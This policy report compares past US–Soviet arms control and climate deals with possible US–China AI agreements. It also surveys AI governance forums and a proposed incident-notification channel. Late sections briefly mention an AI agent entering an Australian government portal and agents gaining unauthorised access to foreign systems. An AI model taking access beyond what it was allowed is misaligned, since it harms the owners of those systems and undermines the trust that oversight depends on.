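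Several important countries refused to sign. Pakistan would not join without India, and neither Argentina nor Chile would join without Brazil. France, China and the three South American countries joined in the 1990s, while India, Pakistan and Israel never did. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier treats the spread of nuclear weapons as many separate prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. He argues that the superpowers could address these dilemmas with a mixture of threats and bribes, so talks between pairs of countries were an efficient part of building a multilateral system. On this view, after Washington and Moscow had a text they both liked, they still had to persuade other governments separately, and they failed to persuade India.

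The negotiators could also use an existing inspection body, the IAEA. The two superpowers had worked together to create it in the 1950s, according to research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller summarised in the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). No international agency has a comparable right to inspect AI companies.

### Biological and chemical weapons

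Washington and Moscow used matching drafts again for biological weapons. A multilateral treaty, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, had already banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Britain later proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the United States supported it. Moscow criticised the British draft for two years because it wanted a single treaty that also covered gases, according to *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Moscow dropped this demand in March 1971.

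On 5 August, the two sides submitted drafts that were identical except for the title, according to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*. By 28 September, twelve countries had sponsored a joint version, the *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Bacteriological Weapons* (1971). The General Assembly approved the result in December by 110 votes to none. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, after 22 governments had ratified it, according to ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

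The convention promised assistance to other countries, a provision that *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'* (Zanders, 2018) counts among its more obscure. It also required the parties to continue negotiating about chemical weapons. In *Ban on Biological Weapons*, Senator Edmund Muskie welcomed the draft in August 1971 as a possible first step towards eliminating chemical weapons too. The convention had no inspection system, however, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after joining. Governments later tried to add inspections, but those talks collapsed in 2001.

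The chemical weapons treaty took much longer. A UN-linked conference in Geneva had been working on it since 1980. In September 1989, at a meeting in Wyoming, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles and to allow visits and inspections. In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and cut each stockpile to 5,000 tonnes. Together the two countries held more than 90% of the chemical weapons that governments later declared.

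The United States at first wanted to keep a small stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. It dropped that condition in 1991, which made it easier to write a convention with the same ban for everyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. Other members got a promise of help against chemical attack and some protection for peaceful trade in chemicals. The US–Soviet agreement of 1990 never entered into force, but the wider convention succeeded without it and did most of what that agreement was meant to do. The United States, however, finished destroying its declared stockpile only in 2023.

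### Two climate agreements between Obama and Xi

The United States and China have helped to widen agreements before. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work through the Montreal Protocol to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that warm the climate. Micronesia and Mauritius had proposed using the Protocol for this in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico had made a similar proposal, but India and China, the largest producer of HFCs, had resisted.

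The 2013 understanding contained no figures or deadlines. Governments then negotiated for more than three years before adopting the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, with different schedules for different countries. Rich countries had to begin cutting HFC use in 2019, China and most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024, and India and several others have until 2028 to do so. Developing countries can get money from an existing fund to help them comply. Gilligan's model of separate limits for each member fits this outcome well, since India accepted an agreement that required less of it at the start.

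On 12 November 2014, Obama and Xi jointly announced national climate targets. The United States would cut emissions by 26 to 28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China would aim to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030. Thirteen months later, almost 200 parties adopted the Paris Agreement. The agreement's language on the different responsibilities of rich and poor countries closely follows a phrase in the joint announcement.

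But governments had already decided in 2011 to complete a climate agreement by 2015, and in 2013 that countries would propose their own contributions. The US–China announcement made that plan much more credible because the two largest emitters had both proposed targets. In the Paris Agreement, small island states won a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C, and poorer countries won commitments on finance. The agreement does not make countries meet their targets, and the United States has left it twice, in 2020 and in January 2026. An AI agreement that depended on a president's personal support could be just as easy to leave.

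### The agreements that stayed small

From the first agreements in 1972 to New START in 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) never brought another established nuclear power into their limits on nuclear arsenals. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined one treaty in 1992, but only because they had inherited Soviet weapons. The arms talks had many of the advantages that people hope for in AI talks, since the two countries held most of the weapons, negotiated repeatedly and eventually accepted detailed inspections.

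These limits gave smaller nuclear powers little reason to join. A treaty that set the same high ceiling for everyone would have allowed China, Britain and France to build many more weapons, while a freeze at existing numbers would have locked them into a permanent disadvantage. China has the same objection today. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to The New Indian Express. New START expired in February 2026. Donald Trump wants China to join a replacement, but Beijing has consistently rejected three-way reductions.

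The first summit of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, did not resolve this. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the three governments published nearly identical texts. In the Global Times version, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promise a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention arms reductions. The Korea Times reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration was not binding.

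The Shenzhen declaration's best-known sentence, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, echoes Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address. The United States and the Soviet Union repeated it in a joint statement in 1985, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council did so in January 2022. Britain and France joined the 2022 statement but not the Shenzhen declaration, so the number of countries making the pledge together rose from two to five and then fell to three. The declaration was only six days old by 25 November, and the dialogue may still take place.

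The Shenzhen text also calls for reform of the United Nations and warns the International Criminal Court against abusing its jurisdiction. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told reporters, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Large powers can cooperate to weaken international institutions, so AI cooperation between Washington and Beijing would not automatically lead to wider rules.

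### What the two powers contributed

The timing of the successful cases suggests that agreement between the rivals often removed an obstacle. Test ban talks failed for eight years and then succeeded in ten days. The germ weapons treaty was stuck until Moscow changed its position, and governments then finished it within nine months. The Cuban missile crisis also helped by making both superpowers more willing to compromise in 1963, and the end of the Cold War made intrusive inspections of chemical weapons much easier to accept. These influences are hard to separate from the effect of the bilateral agreements.

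These cases are also a biased sample, because historians pay more attention to bilateral talks that led to famous treaties than to talks that led nowhere, such as the 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva. A large group of countries can sometimes make a treaty without the largest powers. The 1997 convention against landmines has more than 160 members, although the United States, Russia and China have never joined. The benefit of agreement between rivals seems to be that they take part themselves, which matters most when they own most of what needs controlling.

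The table measures time from the rivals' first joint text to the adoption or opening for signature of the wider one.

| Case | What the rivals settled first | Earlier wider efforts | Time to a wider text | What others obtained | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A link for emergencies | Proposals in the Geneva committee, 1962 | None; the first copy came after three years | Their own separate lines | No shared network |
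| Test ban, 1963 | A ban that needed no inspections | Talks from 1955 | Open to others almost at once | Less fallout | Testing moved underground |
| NPT, 1968 | A ban on transferring nuclear weapons | Irish proposal at the UN, 1959 | 10 months | Peaceful technology, a disarmament article, a time limit | India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | A ban separate from chemical weapons | British proposal, 1969 | 8 months | Promise of assistance, further talks | No inspections; Soviet cheating |
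| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Data exchange, then large cuts | Talks from 1980 | 3 years 3 months | Equal duties, help against attack | Destruction finished years late |
| HFC gases, 2016 | Use of the Montreal Protocol | Proposals from 2009 | 3 years 4 months | Later deadlines, money | Slow start: first cuts only in 2019 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | A national target for each | Talks from 2011 | 13 months | Finance, the 1.5°C aim | Two American withdrawals |
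| Nuclear arsenals, 1972–2026 | Limits on numbers | General disarmament talks | Never | Little directly | The last treaty expired |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | An undated nuclear dialogue | Five-power statement, 2022 | None so far | Nothing specific | No timetable |

### How AI compares

As in most of these cases, AI has a few leading producers, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover a large part of the problem, as the chemical weapons accords did. But nuclear weapons were highly concentrated too, and the agreements on arsenals stayed bilateral. An agreement's prospects also depend on what it would require of countries that are behind. China has about one-eighth as many nuclear warheads as the United States and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about one-seventh as much AI compute. If the United States proposed freezing compute at present levels, China could reject the freeze because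 it would lock in a disadvantage, the same reason it rejects limits on warheads. Requirements to report incidents or test models would not have that effect.

The successful talks also took place alongside a wider negotiation that needed the two powers to agree, and AI has no equivalent. Diplomats had spent years on a test ban before July 1963, and a conference had already drafted much of the chemical weapons treaty by 1989. Governments discuss AI in many places, but no comparable worldwide conference is close to finishing a treaty on frontier models. If Washington and Beijing reached an agreement next year, governments would still have to do most of the work of negotiating a wider treaty.

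Many of the earlier agreements also dealt with things that inspectors could count or other countries could detect from a distance. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves radioactive traces, and inspectors can weigh a stock of nerve gas. AI chips are physical objects too, but smuggling makes it hard to know how many are in China. Model weights are even harder to track because a thief can copy them without removing the original. The biological weapons treaty is a discouraging precedent because the other members could not see what the Soviet Union was doing in its laboratories.

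The other difficulty is speed. More than three years passed between the first American and Soviet accord on chemical weapons and the convention. That delay was manageable because the main poison gases changed little during the negotiations. AI companies replace their strongest models in months, so a treaty that listed dangerous models or fixed a technical threshold could be out of date before it opened for signature. The members would need a way to update its definitions without renegotiating the whole text, and a founders' veto like the one in the test ban treaty would make updates much harder.

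## Which international forums for AI safety already exist?

No existing forum has all three things that a wider AI agreement would probably need: the United States and China as members, technical staff, and the power to bind governments. The United Nations, the AI summits, APEC and the G20 (a group of large economies) include both countries but produce voluntary texts. China is outside the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies whose permanent staff work on AI, and outside the Council of Europe, which has an AI treaty. The United States is outside the new AI organisation that China is setting up in Shanghai.

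| Forum | Start | Members | United States and China | What it can decide | Recent output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | August 2025 | 40 experts | Experts sit personally; Washington voted against the appointments | Publishes assessments | First report, July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025 | Open to all 193 UN members | Both may attend; the US sent working-level officials | Nothing binding | Co-chairs' summary of the July 2026 session |
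| AI summits | November 2023 | No fixed membership | Both attend but do not always sign | Voluntary declarations | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Agreement signed July 2026 | 38 signatories | China only | A council decides on its work | First ratifications, November 2026 |
| OECD work on AI | AI principles, 2019 | 38 OECD countries; others also accept the principles | US only | Recommendations and reporting methods | Principles revised in 2024 |
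| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | May 2023 | Seven countries and the EU | US only | A voluntary code for companies | Reporting scheme updated in May 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened September 2024 | European and other signatories | US signed; China has not | Legal duties for states that ratify | The treaty text |
| APEC | 1989 | 21 economies | Both | Voluntary measures, by consensus | AI initiative for 2026–2030 |
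| G20 | 1999 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | Political pledges, by consensus | Johannesburg declaration, 2025, without the US |

### The paired UN resolutions of 2024

In 2024 the United States and China each wrote a resolution on AI for the UN General Assembly, and each co-sponsored the other's. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. This is the clearest case so far of the two countries accommodating each other on AI and producing texts that every UN member accepted.

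The American resolution came first, on 21 March, with more than 120 co-sponsors. It covered "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. In it, governments agreed that human rights apply throughout an AI system's life, encouraged testing before release, and promised to help developing countries gain access to the technology. Most of the Assembly considered this access a higher priority than the risks of frontier models.

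China's resolution followed on 1 July, with more than 140 co-sponsors. It dealt with *capacity-building*, which here means giving countries the skills, data and computing infrastructure to use and regulate AI themselves. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Chinese diplomats often use when objecting to American export controls. The United States supported the resolution but did not change its controls.

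Both governments could present the result as consistent with their aims. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary, with the American one more general and the Chinese one about capacity. A spokesman for the American mission said negotiators had shaped the Chinese text to further the approach Washington had set out in March.

The unproductive Geneva talks of 14 May took place between the two votes, so the two countries' cooperation in New York did not depend on success in Geneva. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November, they mentioned that they had co-sponsored each other's resolutions, alongside their understanding on nuclear weapons.

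The two countries managed this partly because they avoided the hardest subjects. Both resolutions covered only civilian AI, and neither obliged any country to limit its industry, share its chips or open its laboratories. Each government also kept control of its own draft, which was easier than agreeing on a single text. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union wrote for the nuclear and biological weapons treaties took much more work because those treaties would legally bind governments.

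In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology that included a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. It is hard to know how much the paired resolutions helped, because a UN advisory group had already been working on the idea. In a UN profile of the panel, Minkara traces it directly to that group's recommendation.

The General Assembly created both bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025. That morning, the Trump administration demanded a vote on a separate resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only government to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The administration did not demand a vote on AI, but less than six months later it was objecting to both bodies.

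### The scientific panel

The 40 members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Each year they are to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The founding resolution allows no more than two members of any one nationality, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four of the 40 seats.

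The Assembly voted on the whole list on 12 February 2026, at the United States' request. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 members did not vote. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee because of his reported links to a state-owned bank. China's representative wanted the panel to focus on capacity-building.

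Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, chair the panel. They presented its first report in Geneva in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the panel's findings that matter for the US–China talks. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late for governments to act.

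The co-chairs left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. That may make the panel easier for rival governments to use, since they can accept a finding without accepting anyone's preferred law. But the panel reviews existing research and has no right to examine an unreleased model or a confidential incident report. Governments also do not approve its findings line by line, as they do with the UN climate panel's summaries, so receiving the report commits them to very little.

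### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

UN members are supposed to discuss the panel's findings at the Dialogue. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, its meetings last up to two days, take place alongside other UN conferences in Geneva or New York, and cover safety, unequal access to AI, human rights and how national rules fit together. Its mandate excludes military AI, so members could discuss civilian incidents there but not the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

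The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. Accounts of attendance differ. Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 UN members as taking part. The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reports more than 170 countries and more than 4,200 people in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. By any of these counts, the session brought together more countries than any of the forums outside the UN.

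The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

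The session's main result was a summary written by the co-chairs. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence". The first two are AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks, and the persistent gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills. Governments did not adopt a common scale of risk or a procedure for reporting incidents. In January, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a staged plan for the Dialogue with agreed priorities, which would have given later sessions something more definite to build on.

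Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity as other routes to cooperation close. At a closed discussion that Brookings helped to organise in July, several participants saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found it too abstract. The session's results do seem too abstract, but so many governments were unlikely to agree on detailed rules in two days.

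The Dialogue's next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues report that the Assembly has not yet authorised any later sessions. The scientific panel has a mandate until 2029, so it could outlast the forum meant to discuss its work. UN members will review the Global Digital Compact at the same time as the May session and could extend the Dialogue then.

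### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, to discuss the dangers of frontier models. South Korea, France and India have held the later ones. The United States and China have both signed only the first and the most recent of the main declarations:

| Summit | Signatories of the main ministerial or final text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
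| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at publication | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley, governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also supported the work that became the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review separate from the UN panel's. In Seoul, ministers promised to work on thresholds for severe risks. China did not sign, but the Chinese AI company Zhipu and fifteen other companies promised to publish how they would measure and limit the dangers of their strongest models. Companies can therefore make safety commitments that their government has not endorsed,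 though nobody can force them to comply.

France broadened the Paris summit to include investment and public access to AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation, and the United States refused to sign the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the statement did too little on national security. A year later, India's summit concentrated on sharing the benefits of AI, and the United States and China again signed the same text. They may have found the New Delhi text easier to accept because it required little on frontier safety. Their signatures are better evidence that they are willing to appear in the same forum than that they agree about dangerous models.

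Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The series has no permanent secretariat or fixed membership, and each host sets the agenda, which makes the summits unusually adaptable. Switzerland could devote a session to a US–China scale of AI risks if both countries agreed, without amending a charter. But the host after Switzerland would not have to continue the work.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

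China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organisation is meant to promote international cooperation and "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023. In the same speech, he said that a handful of countries could not govern AI.

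Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, listed 37 members in August. Most are in Asia and Africa, and the largest include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The United States, India, Japan and all EU countries are absent. A Chinese research centre estimated that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's population, but the share is closer to 40% based on national population figures, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of those people.

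WAICO is not yet a working organisation. As of 25 November, no public record showed that enough countries had ratified the agreement for it to begin work. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the then 38 signatories to do so. The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Klerk, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two.

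WAICO's founding agreement sets up a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. According to SESEC, their main work will be capacity-building, matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN. Limiting frontier models is not among those priorities. WAICO might therefore help a government in Zambia or Laos deal with an AI incident, but it seems less suited to deciding when a Chinese company should stop training a model.

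Any state may apply to join WAICO, and its council can admit non-members as observers, so the United States could in principle attend without a vote. Countries can take part in both American and Chinese projects. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks after it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. SESEC asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards. That will depend on how the council votes and who pays for the secretariat. WAICO's members have yet to settle its leadership.

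### The OECD and the Hiroshima scheme

The OECD has the most developed technical work on AI policy of any forum outside the UN. Its members adopted principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019 and revised them in 2024, and several non-members, including Brazil and Singapore, have also accepted them. The OECD collects information on national policies, maintains a public database of AI incidents taken from news reports, and has published definitions and a common format for reporting incidents. American and Chinese officials working on the incident channel could borrow some of this work, though the OECD's categories include many everyday harms that would not justify a warning between governments.

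China does not belong to the OECD, but it has accepted part of the OECD's work before. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles drawn from those the OECD had adopted a month earlier. This shows that a text can move from a group without China to one that includes it within weeks. But the governments agreed on broad values such as transparency and human-centred AI, so their agreement is not evidence that Beijing would accept detailed tests written in a forum it had not joined.

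The G7 also relies on the OECD. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 members began the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD launched a reporting scheme in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they assess risks, test their models and deal with incidents. No inspector checks their answers. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published the first reports that April.

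G7 officials updated the reporting scheme in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted at Évian, France, in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. The leaders concentrated on protecting children online but also discussed sharing information about incidents. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions, but did not include China in that group. The G7 could therefore develop a reporting method, but would need another forum to offer it to Beijing.

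### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has produced the first international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed. The treaty takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. None had done so by September 2025. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but the signature alone does not oblige the country to apply the treaty.

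States that ratify the treaty must ensure that their public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also require measures to identify and reduce risks. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's duties or take different measures to the same end. The treaty excludes national defence and gives governments wide freedom on national security. An accident with a civilian model could fall under it, but much of what the United States and China want to discuss probably would not.

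China took no part in the negotiations. It could join only by invitation, after the treaty took effect, and every party would have to agree. This gives each party a veto over new members, similar to the founders' veto in the 1963 test ban. That veto would make the treaty a difficult base for a US–China agreement. Its signatories overlap slightly with WAICO's, since Georgia has signed both.

### APEC and the G20

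APEC's main advantage is that its members are economies rather than states, so Taiwan, with its chip factories, can belong alongside China and the United States. This makes APEC one of very few official forums that include all three places needed for an agreement about chips. But Beijing would probably resist any arrangement that treated Taiwan as an equal government.

APEC's members make decisions by consensus and carry them out voluntarily. At their meeting in South Korea in late 2025, they adopted an AI initiative for 2026–2030, mainly about innovation, skills and infrastructure. Trump had left before the leaders' session, where Xi promoted WAICO. During China's year as host, ministers were due to discuss digital policy and AI in July 2026, and the leaders met in Shenzhen in November. An exchange of testing methods would fit APEC's voluntary approach well. A duty to report dangerous incidents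 would be harder, because nobody could enforce it.

The G20 is a stronger political forum because its leaders represent most of the world's economy, including India, Brazil and the EU. But it has no permanent secretariat, and the country in the chair has a lot of influence. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, where the other members adopted a declaration that covered AI. Trump then announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 meetings, which the United States is hosting. Because a full member can be left out over a dispute with the host, the G20 is poorly suited to promising countries permanent access to AI warnings. It can still endorse a short text quickly, as it did in 2019, and Trump and Xi both expect to attend the summit in Miami in December.

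### Membership, staff and legal force

Of these forums, the UN Dialogue, the AI summits, APEC and the G20 are open to both the United States and China. The Dialogue has the widest membership but only low-level American participation. APEC and the G20 have the attention of both countries' leaders in most years, but APEC is limited to the Pacific rim and the G20 gives most smaller countries no seat of their own. The two leaders' attention probably matters more than the number of countries present for a first announcement, but the number of countries matters more for warnings about a system spreading across many networks.

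The forums that include both the US and China have fewer people to do technical work. The summits and the G20 rely on the host government's officials, and APEC has a small secretariat in Singapore. The UN can draw on its scientific panel and on the International Telecommunication Union, its agency for communications technology, which organises work on AI testing. The OECD has more experience with company reports and incident data. None of these bodies routinely tests frontier models before release. Developers run those tests themselves, sometimes with government-backed AI safety institutes, several of which belong to a network that China has not joined.

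Legally binding rules are even rarer. General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations. The UN Security Council can bind every member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could only enforce what both had already agreed on. The OECD can also adopt binding decisions, but its members chose a recommendation for AI. The Council of Europe's treaty creates legal duties for states that ratify it. The WAICO agreement creates an organisation but, judging by its announced priorities, few duties for AI developers.

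These weaknesses are less serious for some results of the US–China talks than for others. A common scale of AI risks needs technical staff to write it and wide acceptance to be useful, but not legal force at first. The two governments could draft one, ask the scientific panel to compare it with published evidence, and bring it to the UN Dialogue in New York. Washington would then have to use a UN process it has opposed, though it could present the scale at the G20 instead. Limits on training dangerous models would need much more, because a country that accepted them would want assurance that its rivals had too.

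## How could the incident channel and the military pledge be opened to other countries?

Other governments could join two US–China confidence-building measures on AI without limiting their own industries. One is the planned incident channel, and the other is the leaders' understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. The channel is probably easier to widen, because the military understanding still has no published text. The channel also has a precedent in the worldwide agreement that governments have had since 1986 to warn each other of nuclear accidents. AI incidents can already affect countries outside the US–China talks, as when an American company's AI agent entered an Australian government portal in 2026.

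### The parts of an incident channel

The idea of an incident channel predates the current talks. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argued for one about three weeks after the Geneva meeting. On 20 September 2026, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

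Accounts conflict on whether the channel is in operation yet. In early October, CCTV News quoted Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, an American policy and cultural organisation, as saying he understood that it was already running. But *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) described the system as one Washington still planned to propose. Brown's account fits better with the Chinese negotiators' list for November, which listed the basic rules as still unsettled.

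A company has to warn its own government before that government can warn another. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would therefore first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. No US federal law specifically requires this. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that bills on the subject have stalled in Congress, and that the voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in September contains no reporting deadline and no duty to inform a regulator. California has required some reports since January 2026, but its law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a company might not have to report an agent that merely copied files from a foreign server.

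The Chinese government has more power over its companies, and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control. Lee and Hedlin see divided responsibility as China's weakness. Several ministries share supervision of AI, and many of the best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records.

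Governments would then have to agree on what an incident is. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the fund manager Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. Chinese negotiators want to start by classifying risks, which China's AI Safety Governance Framework already does. The framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, grades risks and covers cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recommends the framework as a reference document for the talks.

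American analysts have mostly offered examples of AI incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the United States and China would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

Accidents are an easier subject than deliberate attacks for a channel with many members, because a government reporting an accident only has to admit an embarrassment, not accuse someone who may be another member. Governments also need to warn each other quickly about accidents, because an accident can look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, warned that if AI agents entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that it was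 not attacking.

Most accidents are too small to interest a foreign government, so the members also need a threshold for using the channel. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the US or China. This trigger would apply even if the agent caused no damage, but it would not cover intrusions in other countries. For incidents that affect nuclear command systems or similar infrastructure, Sisson wants communication to reach both leaders quickly.

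A threshold based on what happened in an incident is easier to share with other countries than one based on a model's capabilities. Under a June 2026 executive order, American agencies use a secret benchmark to decide which models have dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Asia Society. The United States could hardly share that benchmark with China, let alone with forty other countries.

Each government also needs an office to send and receive the warnings. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" on both sides. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing frontier models but cannot give companies orders. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, about a sixth of what Britain's AI safety institute receives. Bessent has the president's authority, but his staff is small and his department has little experience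 with AI. China has no agency equivalent to CAISI, and its main AI safety association is a network of research institutions. Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff could work at existing safety institutes or new regulators.

Countries that join later would have an easier task, because a government can receive warnings without testing frontier models. It needs an office that answers at any hour and can find the owner of the affected computers. Many governments already have a computer emergency response team that does this for ordinary cyberattacks.

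The Chinese proposals in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* include a reporting deadline, a list of information to share, and consequences for failing to report, though the consequences may be the state media account's own idea. The proposals give no figure for the deadline, but *Incident reporting*, a policy proposal for the two governments, suggests 48 hours. Each report would summarise the failure, its impact, whether the developer has contained it, and the follow-up measures. The 48 hours would run from the incident, which is too early because a developer may not discover it for weeks. Companies could at least meet a deadline that ran from discovery.

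The two proposals also disagree about penalties. *Incident reporting* recommends voluntary and confidential reports without punishment, so that nobody has a reason to hide a failure. The Chinese account calls for binding constraints on the grounds that an oral promise is too weak. As a compromise, each government could penalise its own companies for concealing incidents, and the governments could promise not to sanction each other over incidents they report promptly.

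Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models. American officials will therefore be reluctant to describe how a model works. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation for this reason. An official can name the affected model and confirm that its developer has stopped it without explaining how the developer built it.

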